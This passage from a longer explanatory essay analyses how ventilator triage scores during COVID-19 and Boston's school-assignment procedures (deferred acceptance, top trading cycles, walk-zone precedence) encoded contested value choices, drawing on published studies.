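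Their third reason is that the predictions may be out of date. Many early plans excluded people with cystic fibrosis whose lung function was below 30 percent of the predicted level. The states had copied this cutoff from a 2004 Ontario plan, which was meant to exclude people with conditions that killed more than half of patients within one or two years. Ne'eman and colleagues traced the cutoff to a 1992 study of patients treated in the 1970s and 1980s. By the time Ontario wrote its plan, people with that level of lung function were already living longer than its criterion assumed.

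A state could answer that objection by updating its figures, but more data would not answer the claim that emergency care exists to save lives, whatever their length. Someone who holds that view would reject the added points even if doctors could predict long-term survival perfectly, so they are in effect asking for a constraint.

Govind Persad, a legal scholar, defended the use of prognosis. According to Ne'eman and colleagues, he argued that a policy that gives some disabled patients lower priority can still be expected to save more disabled people overall, since more people survive. They reply that civil rights law protects individuals, and that a hospital can't justify discriminating against one disabled patient by pointing to others who benefit.

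The strength of Persad's point depends on the prediction. It is strong for short-term survival, where ignoring prognosis would clearly lead to more deaths, and for the expected length of treatment. If one patient needs a ventilator for 20 days and two others need it for 10 days each, treating the first may save one life when two could have been saved. Ne'eman and colleagues concede that ignoring length of treatment would save fewer people, but argue that disability law requires accepting some inefficiency for the sake of equality. The argument from lives saved does not support counting long-term survival, however. In the example of A and B, counting it means that 20 fewer people survive per 100 ventilators. Defenders of counting it need the separate claim that years of life matter too, which White and Lo made.

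### How the plans changed

Ne'eman and colleagues also tracked how the rules changed, using 58 versions of plans from 35 states, the latest from January 2021. They recorded whether each version excluded categories of patients, counted long-term survival, counted the resources a patient would need, protected people's own ventilators from reallocation, and adjusted SOFA for disabilities. Seventeen of the 35 states had revised their plans.

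Almost all of the 23 revisions moved toward what disability groups wanted. The exceptions were New Mexico, Arizona and Alabama, which added long-term survival, and Vermont, which added exclusions. Plans revised before June 2020 still resembled those that states had never updated. Plans revised later differed from the never-updated ones on every measure except long-term survival.

Ne'eman had done paid consulting for the federal civil rights office, and the study openly scores plans by how well they match disability-rights positions. This matters more for long-term survival than for whether a plan contains a list of exclusions, because the study counted any horizon beyond a few weeks after discharge as long-term. A state that shortened its horizon from ten years to six months would show no change. The researchers acknowledge this, and it probably makes the disagreement over long-term survival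 look more static than it was.

### Massachusetts in three versions

Massachusetts made such a change. In March 2020 its health department convened doctors and ethicists, who issued guidance on April 7 that borrowed the main parts of the Pittsburgh model. Advocates for disabled people, older adults and communities of color objected, and the department issued a revision on April 20. In August it began reconsidering the guidance with a larger group that included the heads of a disability policy organization and the governor's Black advisory commission. After posting a draft for six days of public comment, it issued a third version on October 20.

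*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* describes two forms of the Massachusetts score. In one, patients get two points for a major condition and four for a severely life-limiting one. In the other, they get two points if they will probably die within five years and four if they will probably die within one. The second form apparently came with the April 20 revision. The change stopped penalizing people for a diagnosis alone, but doctors still had to predict survival years ahead. A patient with cancer and eight years to live would have scored two points lower and so received higher priority, while the score of patient A, with four years to live, would not have changed.

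In the October version of its *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), the Massachusetts Department of Public Health dropped the two-point level. It kept the four points for death likely within a year, and required two physicians to agree on that prognosis with a high degree of confidence. Patient A now scored 2 and went ahead of B, who still scored 3. Their order reversed because the department had changed the time horizon, without any new medical finding about either patient.

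The department wrote that the October rule considers duration of benefit "to a limited extent". That is accurate about how many patients this affects, but not about how much it affects them. The four points for the one-year prognosis still outweigh any difference on the SOFA scale. Leaving aside the two points the rule deducts late in pregnancy, an adult with that prognosis still ranks behind every adult without it.

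Two other October changes concerned SOFA itself. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which is part of SOFA, gives worse grades to people who cannot speak clearly or move on command, even when the cause is a long-standing disability that does not affect their survival. The department told triage teams not to raise a score for such a disability unless it directly and substantially affected survival. It also capped the creatinine grade at two for patients with known chronic kidney disease, many of whom are people of color. Disability groups had asked for the first kind of adjustment, and Ne'eman and colleagues regard the second as a new extension of the same idea to racial inequality.

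### Equal scores and unequal risk

A score is well calibrated across groups if patients with the same score die at the same rate in every group. Suppose 40 of every 100 white patients with a given score die, but only 30 of every 100 Black patients with that score do. A rule that treats them alike overstates the Black patients' risk and puts them too far down the priority list, even if the only goal is to save the most lives.

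The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) concluded that SOFA had this fault. It cited evidence that existing scores overestimate deaths among Black patients compared with white ones, and that SOFA is also poor at predicting which COVID-19 patients will die. It suggested replacing SOFA with LAPS2, a severity score that appeared more accurate and better calibrated for racial minorities.

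Other studies apply the rules to past patients to see who would get the lowest priority. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* tested two rules on intensive care patients without COVID-19. One put 4.3 percent of admissions in the lowest-priority group and the other 8.9 percent, and they picked out substantially different people. Both put slightly more non-White patients in that group. A perfectly calibrated score would do the same if non-White patients arrived sicker, so this difference doesn't show miscalibration.

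*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* used records of 674 patients on ventilators during the spring 2020 surge. New York's rule did not worsen existing disparities, but it failed at its main purpose. Of the patients from whom it would have withheld or withdrawn a ventilator, 44.4 percent would have survived with one. Only 34.8 percent of the newly intubated patients who received a reallocated ventilator survived. A later cohort study stated its finding in its title, *Proposed intensive care unit triage models lack predictive validity for hospital mortality*. People who disagreed about life-years had mostly agreed on saving lives, but the triage scores their rules shared may not have predicted survival well enough to do that.

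A better proxy would correct miscalibration but would not help patients who really are more likely to die because they have had worse housing, jobs or medical care. The Pittsburgh group thought fairness required helping them too, so in 2021 it proposed a correction for people from the most disadvantaged neighborhoods. A triage team would enter the patient's home address into a public calculator that rates small areas from 1 to 10 on poverty, education, employment and similar measures. The team would then improve the triage score of anyone from an area rated 8 or above. The group cited major legal and political barriers to using race directly.

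This correction changes the objective. If the score is well calibrated, moving someone up for living in a poor neighborhood means accepting a somewhat lower chance of saving a life to offset an earlier injustice. Massachusetts, also for the sake of equity, had forbidden triage officers to consider socioeconomic status at all. Ne'eman and colleagues doubted that anyone could measure disadvantage exactly, and noted that a correction by neighborhood misses people whose disadvantage isn't concentrated in particular areas.

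The Pittsburgh group also gave up the goal of saving life-years in 2021. Under its new rule, a patient who will probably live three more years ranks equally with one who will live 30, if all else is equal. But it kept age as a tiebreaker, so that a 45-year-old goes ahead of an 85-year-old with a similar score. These positions are consistent if age stands for the years a person has already had, which are fewer for the 45-year-old even if a disease will kill them at 48. The group added a second reason: minority patients were dying of COVID-19 at younger ages, so priority for the young would reduce racial disparities.

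### Dividing the ventilators instead of adding the points

All of these rules combine different considerations into one total. In 2020 the economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez instead proposed a reserve system, in which officials divide the ventilators or vaccine doses into categories and rank people separately for each category. A hospital with ten ventilators might assign eight to the patients most likely to survive and reserve two for the essential workers most likely to survive.

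A points rule and a reserve give different results when the mix of patients changes. Suppose a points rule gives essential workers a one-point advantage. If nearly everyone has the same score, that point puts every worker ahead of every other patient, and workers could take all ten ventilators. If the workers are much sicker than everyone else, they might get none. With the reserve, two workers get ventilators in either case, as long as two need them. The old four-point bonus for hard-to-match kidney patients had a similar weakness to the points rule.

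Negotiators may also find it easier to bargain over shares of the supply than over how to weigh, say, occupation against organ failure. They still have to decide how large each share is, and the order in which they fill the categories can change who gets treated.

Reserves suit vaccines better than ventilators. Officials can divide a shipment of 10,000 doses into shares, but ventilators often become free one at a time, and COVID-19 patients generally arrived one after another, according to the Massachusetts guidance. To use reserves, a hospital would have to keep a running count or leave a ventilator idle for a patient who might not come. A reserve also cannot settle a dispute over a constraint. Setting aside a tenth of the ventilators for the patients with the most years to live would not satisfy someone who thinks life expectancy should never count.

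### Rules that hospitals rarely used

When Scire and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one state that had activated its plan during the pandemic. By October 2021, during the delta surge, a few states and hospitals had activated theirs, according to The Colorado Sun (2021). Idaho did so statewide. A plan could be activated without a triage team scoring patients, because crisis standards also cover measures such as using classrooms for patient care and stretching staff. Hospitals that rationed are harder to count because many state plans let hospitals declare crisis standards on their own, as the federal information service ASPR TRACIE noted. The evidence on how the scores perform therefore comes mostly from simulations.

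The disagreement over prognosis continued after the emergency ended. In December 2020, the National Academy of Medicine, the American Medical Association and other medical bodies endorsed considering only the likelihood of death before discharge or very soon after it. But when Ennis and colleagues reviewed the plans available in June 2023, they found that 21 of the 32 states with detailed triage procedures still considered prognosis beyond discharge. Of the 15 that named a period, six used one year and four used six months. New Jersey and Pennsylvania still used five years, and Oklahoma and Montana told triage officers to consider ten-year survival for cancer patients.

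States also disagreed about how ill a person must be to lose priority. Oklahoma lowered patients' priority for class II heart failure, which causes mild symptoms, while New Mexico did so only for class IV, the most severe of the four standard classes. Hawaii and North Carolina had withdrawn their plans from public view.

*Behind the Scenes (2024)*, a study based on interviews with people involved in state planning, found that urgency had prevented a proper process in early 2020. Existing relationships between health departments and aging, disability and minority groups had helped. It recommended that states revise their plans with those communities and consider keeping a standing committee to review the plans. Some interviewees said a perceived lack of political will to adopt any plan was another barrier.

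## Deciding what an assignment rule rewards: school places in Boston

In Boston, families could improve a child's chance of a school place by filling in a form differently, which patients can't do with a triage score. The school district's own guide suggested how. Each spring, families with a child starting kindergarten or entering grade 1, 6 or 9 listed up to five schools in order, and the district's computer assigned the places. In 2001–02, between 77 and 86 percent of applicants, depending on the grade, got the school they had listed first, so the district seemed to be giving most families what they wanted.

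The district also ranked children for each school. Children already at the school or at one that fed into it came first, then those with a brother or sister there who also lived within walking distance, then other siblings, then other children from the walk zone, then everyone else. Walk-zone priority applied to only half of the seats. A lottery number broke ties.

### How the old rule worked

In the first round under the old rule, each school admitted the children who had listed it first, in priority order, until it ran out of seats or applicants. Those admissions were final. In the second round, schools offered any remaining seats to unplaced children who had listed them second, and so on down the lists. A child who got into none of the listed schools went to the nearest school with space.

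Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, illustrate the rule with six students, i1 to i6, and four schools.

| School | Seats | Priority order |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | i5, i1, i2, i3, then others |
| b | 2 | i5, i6, i3, then others |
| c | 1 | i4, i5, i6, then others |
| d | 1 | i5, i6, then others |

Students i1 and i2 want school a most. Student i3 wants a, then b. Student i4 wants c. Students i5 and i6 want c, then a, then b, then d.

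In the first round, i1 and i2 take both seats at school a, and i4 takes c. In the second round, i3 gets b, but school a is already full when i5 and i6 apply. In the third round, i5 gets the last seat at b, her third choice, and i6 ends up at d, his fourth. Student i5 had the highest priority of anyone at school a and would have got in if she had listed it first instead of second.

The published priorities therefore applied only among children who had put a school in the same position on their lists. A child who listed her brother's school second ranked behind a child with no sibling there who listed it first. In effect, the position a family gave a school was itself a priority, and it outranked both siblings and addresses.

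### Deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance differs only in that schools hold applicants provisionally. A child whom one school turns away applies to the next school on the list with full priority there, even if that displaces another child.

In the example, i1, i2 and i3 apply to a, which holds i1 and i2. The other three apply to c, which holds i4. Then i5 and i6 apply to a. Student i5 has top priority there and displaces i2, while i6 ranks too low and moves on to b. Student i3 has also applied to b, which has room for both. The only school left with a seat i2 can get is d.

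| Student | Old rule | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| i1 | a (1st choice) | a (1st choice) |
| i2 | a (1st choice) | d, if he lists it |
| i3 | b (2nd choice) | b (2nd choice) |
| i4 | c (1st choice) | c (1st choice) |
| i5 | b (3rd choice) | a (2nd choice) |
| i6 | d (4th choice) | b (3rd choice) |

The old rule gives three students their first choice and deferred acceptance gives two, so the old rule does better by that count. But i2 got his seat at school a under the old rule only because i5 filled in her form honestly.

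### What Boston's records showed

In September 2003 the Boston Globe ran a story on the rule's flaws, and the district invited four economists to a meeting, including Pathak and Sönmez, who later helped devise the reserve system for ventilators. Officials doubted that parents ranked schools strategically. The economists asked whether every family near the Lyndon, the most popular elementary school, listed it first. The officials said of course not, because you can't get into the Lyndon without priority, which implied that some parents were ranking strategically.

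If more families list a school first than it has seats, it fills up in the first round, so listing it second is useless. Many parents seem to have known this. In the records the district handed over, the Lyndon had 50 kindergarten seats, and 151 families listed it first but only 45 listed it second. At the Quincy, which had 112 seats, 187 families listed it first and 35 second. A drop like this could also mean that a school appeals strongly to its neighbors and to hardly anyone else, but parents also described their strategies in writing. The West Zone Parents Group, which met to discuss the process, advised its members either to list a popular school first and a less popular "safe" school second, or to list a less popular school first. In emails, parents tried to work out how many younger siblings would enter a particular school that year. The district's own guide told families who wanted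 a better chance of their "first choice" (the quotation marks are the district's) to "consider choosing less popular schools".

Other parents did not know that a popular school could fill up with students who had listed it first. The Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, had 263 seats, and 618 families listed it first, so the 924 who listed it second or third had no chance of getting in. The economists suggest that parents applying to citywide schools had no neighborhood group to warn them.

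It is harder to say how many children lost a place this way. The economists looked at 719 students who had listed at least two schools and got none of them. They calculated that 490 of these students would have got a listed school if they had deleted one or more schools from the top of their list, including 361 who needed to delete only the first. This probably overstates the harm, because the calculation changes one family's list at a time, and two families who both changed theirs might have competed for the same seat. Families also didn't know their lottery numbers in advance, so deleting a first choice would have meant giving up a real chance at it.

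In a revised version of the paper a few months later, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted applicants who put such oversubscribed schools in both of the top two places, which is a mistake whatever a family wants because the second is certain to be full. Of 15,135 applicants, 2,910 made this mistake, and 782 of them got none of the schools they listed. Only 63 of the 782 would have got one by deleting the second school and changing nothing else. That figure is a minimum, and the real number can't be recovered because the records contain only the rankings families submitted, not their true preferences.

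The evidence that poorer families lost most is weak. Subsidized lunches went to 69 percent of all elementary applicants but only 61 percent of those who got none of the schools they listed. Half of that unplaced group then left the public schools, so some had probably taken a chance on a popular school with a private one to fall back on. However, some students put two oversubscribed schools at the top of their list, had only a lottery number to help them at the first, got none of their choices and stayed in the public schools. At all three school levels, these students were a little more likely than other applicants to receive subsidized lunches.

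The economists also simulated each procedure on the 2001–02 lists. The old rule did better on Boston's headline measure, giving 12,273 students their first choice across the three levels, compared with 11,634 under deferred acceptance. But it also left more students without any listed school, 1,059 compared with 801. Families would write different lists under a different rule, so these totals are not forecasts, but they show that which rule looks better depends on the measure. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) tracks the same two outcomes, as shares of students, and concludes that no single measure captures the effects of an assignment rule.

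### Honest lists as equal access

A procedure is strategy-proof if no family can do better by submitting a list that differs from its true preferences. Deferred acceptance has this property because a child rejected by the Lyndon has the same claim on her second choice as if she had listed it first. Strategy-proofness also requires lists long enough to hold every school a family would want, and the economists' version did not limit lists to five schools.

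Economists had usually valued strategy-proofness because honest lists lead to better matches. In Boston, the argument for it became one about fairness. Superintendent Thomas Payzant wrote to the School Committee in May 2005 that a strategy-proof procedure "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who don't strategize or who do it badly. The old rule gave an advantage to parents who knew how to fill in the form, which nobody on the School Committee had decided it should do.

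The equality is limited because families who can afford a home near a good school keep their walk-zone priority, and deferred acceptance enforces that priority more strictly than the old rule did.

The district also had a practical reason. It was debating new zone boundaries and needed to know which schools families wanted, but it couldn't tell from lists that many parents had written tactically. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) likewise criticizes the old rule for making preferences harder to estimate from the data. The school listed first was a proxy for a family's favorite, but the rule gave families a reason to list a different one.

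Six people commented at a public hearing in June 2005, and one opposed the change. One of the supporters had helped draft the city's earlier choice plan. He said he had lost on this issue at the time and had waited 16 years for the vote. When parents phoned him for advice, he had to tell them "don't make your first choice your first choice". So people had disagreed about maximizing first choices since the plan was drafted, and the economists had since given the side that lost then evidence from the district's own files.

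### May two families swap their priorities?

After dropping the old rule, the city still had to choose between the two strategy-proof procedures the economists had offered, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. Top trading cycles lets families exchange priorities. Each child points to her favorite school, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. These arrows always form at least one loop. Every child in a loop gets the school she points to, and the procedure repeats with the remaining children and seats. A loop can be as short as one child and one school that point to each other. In the six-student example, all the loops are of this kind, and the result is the same as under deferred acceptance.

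The results can differ when two children each have a claim to the school the other wants. Suppose schools X and Y have one seat each. Ana has top priority at X but wants Y, and Ben has top priority at Y but wants X. Cal also wants X, where he ranks below Ana and above Ben. Under deferred acceptance, Cal keeps Ben out of X, so Ben takes Y from Ana. Ana then takes X from Cal. Ana and Ben get the schools they like less, and Cal gets neither. Under top trading cycles, Ana and Ben swap, so both get their first choice. Cal still gets neither school, even though he has higher priority at X than Ben.

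In October 2004, the School Committee asked Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues for advice. They replied by asking whether anyone would mind if two students who each preferred the school in the other's walk zone traded places, as they reported in *The Boston Public School Match* while the reform was under way. They also gave some reasons to mind: the district might have to pay for two bus rides, parents who walk their children to a neighborhood school may do that school some good, and a family like Cal's might sue.

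At first nobody seemed to object to top trading cycles, which a community task force had recommended after more than a year of meetings. As more people joined the discussion, opinion shifted against it. Payzant argued that a sibling priority applies to a particular child at a particular school and "should not be traded away". He also thought trading would be harder to explain and might leave parents feeling that they still had to strategize. On July 20, 2005, the committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance.

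On the old lists, top trading cycles gave 11,730 students their first choice and left 823 without a listed school, almost the same as deferred acceptance, so the committee had little basis for choosing between them on these figures. It had to decide what a priority was for. Payzant's argument is convincing for siblings, since the district grants that priority to keep a family's children together, and a family that trades it away defeats the purpose. It is less convincing for walk zones. If the district gives neighbors priority to save on buses, it has its own interest in the priority, which families can't waive. But if the priority is meant to benefit the neighbors, it is hard to see why they shouldn't trade it for something they like better.

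The explanation argument seems weaker. Both procedures are strategy-proof, so under either one the advice to parents is to list the schools they want in order of preference.

A better objection than the one about transparency is that a swap can take a seat from a family that never agreed to it. The economists had told the committee that a child in Cal's position would probably not have got in even without the trade. That is true in the example above, but it becomes false if Y has a second seat. Under deferred acceptance, Ana then gets into Y without a swap, Ben takes the other seat there, and Cal gets X. Top trading cycles still has Ana and Ben swap, so Ben gets X and Cal loses it, while Ana gains nothing because she would have got Y anyway.

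The change also meant that the district had to prepare the public for a drop in the share of families who got the school they listed first, because families who could safely list popular schools would do so.

### Should it matter how much a family cares?

A ranked list shows which school a family prefers, but not how strongly. Abdulkadiroğlu, one of the four economists, later wrote a paper with Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda (2011) arguing that the old rule had let families show how strongly they preferred a school, and that deferred acceptance had removed that option.

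Suppose three children compete for schools A, B and C, with one seat each and no priorities. All three prefer A to B and B to C. Two of them value A at 100, B at 20 and C at 0. The third differs only in valuing B at 90. Under deferred acceptance, all three submit the same list, and a lottery gives each child an equal chance of each school. On average, the first two get (100 + 20 + 0)/3 = 40, and the third gets about 63. Under the old rule, the third child can list B first and be sure of getting it, which is worth 90. The other two list A first, and each has an even chance of getting A or C, for an average of 50. Everyone does better because the child who loses least by missing A does not compete for it.

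Troyan (2012), in *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare*, showed that this result can fail once schools have priorities, as Boston's did. In one of his examples, a single child has priority at B, and each child has a one-in-ten chance of liking B nearly as much as A, without the others knowing. If the child with priority lists A first under the old rule and loses the lottery, another child may already have taken B, leaving her with C. Listing A first is worth about 86 to her when she values B at 90, so she lists B and gets it. Deferred acceptance is worth about 93 to her because she can try for A and keep her claim on B. The other children may still prefer the old rule, so neither procedure is better for everybody.

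Troyan then asked which rule children would choose before they knew their priorities or how strongly they would prefer one school to another. He proved that, from that position, every child does at least as well under the old rule as under any strategy-proof procedure that treats applicants alike. The proof assumes that all children rank the schools in the same order and that every family chooses its rankings well under the old rule, which the families who listed the Timilty second did not. Troyan did not recommend going back to the old rule.

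The risk a family takes is also a flawed measure of how much it cares, because a family that can pay for private school loses less if its gamble on a popular school fails. It may therefore list that school first, while a family that wants the place just as much but can't pay for private school lists a safer one.

Later research has made the factual part of this dispute a little clearer. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, surveyed families about their chances of admission and found that many were mistaken. Given these mistakes, a switch to deferred acceptance would leave families better off on the whole, but an analyst who assumed that they knew their chances would have concluded the opposite. This supports Boston's decision and explains how good theorists could disagree with it.

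Evidence from England gives less support to the equal-access argument. The government banned the old rule nationwide from 2008, partly because parents who misunderstood it lost out. Terrier, Pathak and Ren (2026), in *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance*, compared 16 local authorities that had to switch with 49 that already used deferred acceptance. The ban lowered the measured quality of the schools poorer pupils attended more than it did for better-off pupils. A 2025 draft by Terrier and colleagues put the relative loss at 0.8 percentage points on a measure of how much a school adds to exam success, on which poorer pupils were already 10.4 points behind. The loss was 1.3 points in areas with more competition for places. Their explanation is that well-informed parents had been avoiding the top schools for fear of wasting a first choice, which left places for others, and that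 these parents applied to the top schools again once they could safely list their true preferences. The gap in pupils' own exam results did not widen.

Pathak, who had helped argue for the change in Boston, was one of the researchers who found this. The English result may not carry over to Boston, because it came mainly from selective schools that admit by entrance test, and Boston's exam schools were never part of the assignment procedure. Results from other cities are mixed. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Beijing, researchers estimated that families who strategized would lose more from such a switch than those who didn't, while a study of Barcelona found the reverse.

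## Checking that the procedure delivers the compromise: Boston's walk zones

When Boston adopted deferred acceptance in 2005, it kept a rule that gave children living within about a mile of a school, in its walk zone, priority for half of its seats. The rule dated from 1999, when the district stopped using race and ethnicity to place students. Many people at the time wanted to abandon school choice and return to neighborhood schools. The School Committee kept choice but cut the walk-zone priority from all of a school's seats to half.

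*The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) quotes the committee's reasons. Walk-zone priority at every seat could have let neighbors fill a school, leaving little choice for families whose own walk zone had no school or too few seats. But some families wanted a school close by, and the committee thought the policy should recognize that too. The superintendent hoped the plan would satisfy both factions.

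A child from the walk zone could compete for either half of the seats, so the district's computer needed a rule, called the precedence order, for which half to fill first. As far as Dur and colleagues know, nobody had raised it in a debate about school policy before they did, and people who noticed it tended to consider it a technical detail.

### How the order cancelled the priority

Suppose 100 nearby children and 100 others apply to a school with 100 seats. A lottery gives each child a number from 1 (the best) to 200. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the nearby children get the odd numbers and the others get the even ones.

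With no walk-zone priority, the school admits numbers 1 to 100, which means 50 nearby children and 50 others.

Now suppose the school reserves half of its seats for nearby children and fills those first. The 50 nearby children with the best numbers, 1 to 99, get those seats. Every nearby child still waiting has a number of 101 or worse, so the open seats all go to other children, with numbers 2 to 100. The school admits the same children it would have admitted with no priority.

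If the school fills the open seats first, the children with numbers 1 to 50 take them, and 25 of those children live nearby. The next 50 nearby children then take the reserved seats, for a total of 75 nearby children. If the school reserves every seat, all 100 nearby children get in.

Bad lottery numbers are only part of the problem. If the school filled the reserved seats first but drew new numbers for the open ones, the 50 remaining nearby children would compete on equal terms with 100 others. They would get about 17 of the 50 open seats, bringing the total for nearby children to 67. That is still short of 75, because half of the nearby children would already have reserved seats and would not compete for the open ones.

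Filling the reserved seats first guarantees neighbors a minimum, which matters at a school where few of them apply. If only 60 of the 200 applicants lived nearby, they would get about 30 seats with no priority and 50 with the reserve. Filling the open seats first gives neighbors a bonus on top of what they would have won anyway. A city could reasonably want either, and "half of the seats" describes both. Boston's popular schools were already admitting about half of their students from the walk zone, so a guaranteed minimum of half made little difference there.

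### What the assignment records showed

Dur and colleagues, including Pathak and Sönmez, who had been on the team that advised Boston in 2005, reran the assignments for 2009 to 2012 under different rules, keeping the families' lists and lottery numbers the same. This was a fair test because deferred acceptance gives families no reason to change their lists when priorities change. The table shows the results for the 8,333 applicants to K1, the kindergarten grade that children enter at four.

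| Rule | Nearby children admitted in the 100-seat example | K1 applicants placed in a walk-zone school |
|---|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 50 | 3,849 (46.2%) |
| Half the seats reserved, filled first | 50 | 3,879 (46.6%) |
| Boston's actual order | | 3,930 (47.2%) |
| Half the seats reserved, filled last | 75 | 4,570 (54.8%) |
| Every seat reserved | 100 | 4,787 (57.4%) |

Only 3 percent of these applicants got a different result than they would have without walk-zone priority. Priority at every seat would have changed the result for 19 percent.

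Filling the reserved seats last instead of first would have put 691 more children, or 8.3 percent of applicants, in nearby schools. That is almost three-quarters of the 938-child difference between no priority and full priority. Compared with Boston's actual order, which let children with a sibling at a school outside their walk zone try for the open seats first, the gain would have been 640 children. The effects were smaller in grade 6, where more students were staying at a school they already attended.

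Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018) also found, in *Reserve Design*, that Boston's rule produced about the same result as reserving 5 to 10 percent of the seats and filling them last. Families believed that 50 percent of the seats were reserved.

This went unnoticed for more than a decade, probably for two reasons. The order changed which families got seats but made almost no difference to how many got their first choice, the figure Boston had watched most closely before 2005. The schools also looked more local than the percentages in the table suggest, because those percentages include the roughly one quarter of K1 applicants who got no place in this round. Among the children who did get a place, 63 percent were in a walk-zone school, which people could have taken as a sign that the priority was working.

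Officials also could not have relied on reasoning about one school at a time. Dur and colleagues constructed an example with three schools in which reserving one more seat lowers the total number of children in nearby schools, because the children it displaces take other children's places elsewhere. They found no such reversal in Boston's overall figures, but had to run the whole assignment to find out.

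### Why the city dropped the priority

In January 2012, Mayor Thomas Menino promised a system that would prioritize sending children to schools closer to home. He complained that a dozen children from one street probably attended a dozen different schools. The district proposed plans that would divide the city into more zones or end school choice. It held more than 70 public meetings, and more than 3,000 parents gave their views.

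Some supporters of neighborhood schools suspected that the walk-zone priority was too weak, but they couldn't explain why, since neighbors had first claim on half of the seats and could also compete for the rest. In January 2013, the mayor's advisory committee learned the reason from the economists' research. District staff immediately recommended a "compromise" order, which would fill half of the reserved seats, then the open seats, then the other reserved seats. In the 100-seat example, this order admits 63 nearby children. In Boston's K1 data, it put 50.7 percent of applicants in walk-zone schools, exactly midway between the results of the two extreme orders.

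The staff's repair was dropped during the debate. Supporters of neighborhood schools argued that the error had shut hundreds of children out of schools near home, and that only a different order would honor the 1999 policy. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council, a regional body that favored choice, wanted to keep the existing order, arguing that any further advantage for neighbors would hurt Black and Hispanic students most because they relied more on schools outside their walk zones. Other supporters of choice wanted to abolish the priority because it had so little effect.

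The city councillor in charge of education asked why anyone would bother to remove a priority that changed nothing. The question was reasonable, but the councillor overlooked the option of repairing the priority, which would have changed a great deal.

The advisory committee recommended keeping the order and revisiting the subject in two years. Superintendent Carol Johnson overruled the committee in March 2013 and proposed dropping the priority. The city was about to adopt a plan that limited most families to schools near home, and she thought it unwise to favor proximity twice. She also objected that people believed in an advantage that did not exist, and she wanted the new system to work in "an honest and transparent way". The School Committee agreed, but the change covered only elementary and middle schools. When Dur and colleagues wrote that April, admission to grade 9 still used the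 50-50 split with the old order.

### Who had been content with the error

The planning council's position is the clearest evidence that some people preferred the error to the stated policy, because the council knew what the order did and wanted to keep it. Dur and colleagues suggest that the 50-50 split appealed to sophisticated supporters of choice because they seemed to be giving something up when they weren't. This is a guess about their motives, and the council had openly given a different reason. Someone who worried about access for Black and Hispanic students could have opposed fixing the error without wanting to mislead anyone.

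The 1999 policy did not clearly promise what the other side wanted, either. The committee wrote that the remaining seats "are open to students outside of the walk zone". Dur and colleagues take this to mean open competition that includes neighbors. But a parent could have read it as half the seats for neighbors and half for everyone else, which is close to how seats at popular schools were divided. Once the order became public, each side could defend the interpretation that suited it.

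The discovery showed that the two sides had agreed on a number without agreeing on its effect, but it did not settle how much living nearby should count. Dur and colleagues took no position on that question, or on whether Boston should have had a walk-zone priority at all. By dropping the priority, the city made the accidental result official and kept placements almost as they had been. It then gave proximity a large role elsewhere in the system, in determining which schools a family could list.

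### The home-based plan

Under the old plan, families could list any school in their third of the city or within a mile of home, plus some citywide schools. The home-based plan, which began with the 2014–15 school year, builds a separate list for each address. It sorts schools into tiers using state test results. Each list includes the two nearest schools in the top tier, the four nearest in the top two tiers and the six nearest in the top three, along with every school within a mile and a few others.

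In *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston*, Pathak and Shi (2013) had told the city that shorter lists of nearby schools would cut travel and busing costs and help neighbors' children attend school together, but might reduce diversity and some families' access to good schools. They left the city to decide how to weigh these effects.

Much of this happened. *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy* (O'Brien, Hill and Contreras, 2018) found that children traveled less, with the longest quarter of kindergarten trips falling by half a mile each way. Schools became somewhat less integrated by race and neighborhood, though the evaluators did not find the size of the change alarming. But the plan didn't create neighborhood schools. Children from the average neighborhood attended as many different schools as before, so Menino's complaint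 about the dozen children still applied.

Access to good schools also remained unequal, partly because the plan counted schools and ignored competition for their seats. Suppose two families each have two top-tier schools on their lists, and each pair of schools has 100 seats in total. If 100 children want the seats near the first family and 300 want those near the second, the lists look equally good, but the second family's child has a third of the first child's chance of getting a seat. According to the Dorchester Reporter's *Report asserts that assignment system fails city's minority students*, Roxbury, Mattapan and Dorchester had one-third of the practical access to top-tier schools found in some other parts of the city. O'Brien and colleagues stress that such gaps existed before the plan, which did nothing to remove them.

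They also found that the system that replaced the walk-zone priority, which the city had just abolished because it didn't work as advertised, had a similar fault in its first years. To build lists for grade 6, the district chose the best nearby schools from those with a kindergarten, then deleted any that had no grade 6. Some families therefore had fewer top-tier schools on their lists than the policy guaranteed.

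The evaluators concluded that no assignment rule can offer everyone a good school close to home as long as good schools are unevenly spread. According to a commentary in CommonWealth Beacon, both supporters and opponents of the reform had already said this in 2012 and 2013.

Boston Public Schools' *Student Assignment Policy* sets out the home-based plan for kindergarten through grade 8 and keeps high schools open to the whole city. Mayor Michelle Wu's administration has said it intends to review assignment, starting with the quality tiers (*Mayor plans to revamp Boston's school assignment policy*). Enrollment fell by 4.2 percent in a year (Daniel, 2026, *BPS student enrollment continues steady drop*), and in December 2026 the School Committee voted 6–1 to close three schools (Adame, 2026, *Boston School Committee votes to close Charlestown High School despite backlash*).

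Boston also still divides seats by rule at its exam schools, where applicants compete for 80 percent of the places against others in their own socioeconomic tier (WBUR, 2025). San Francisco has chosen proximity more openly, and from fall 2028 it will guarantee every elementary pupil a neighborhood school (Boehm, 2026, *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery*).

### Work visas under a single law

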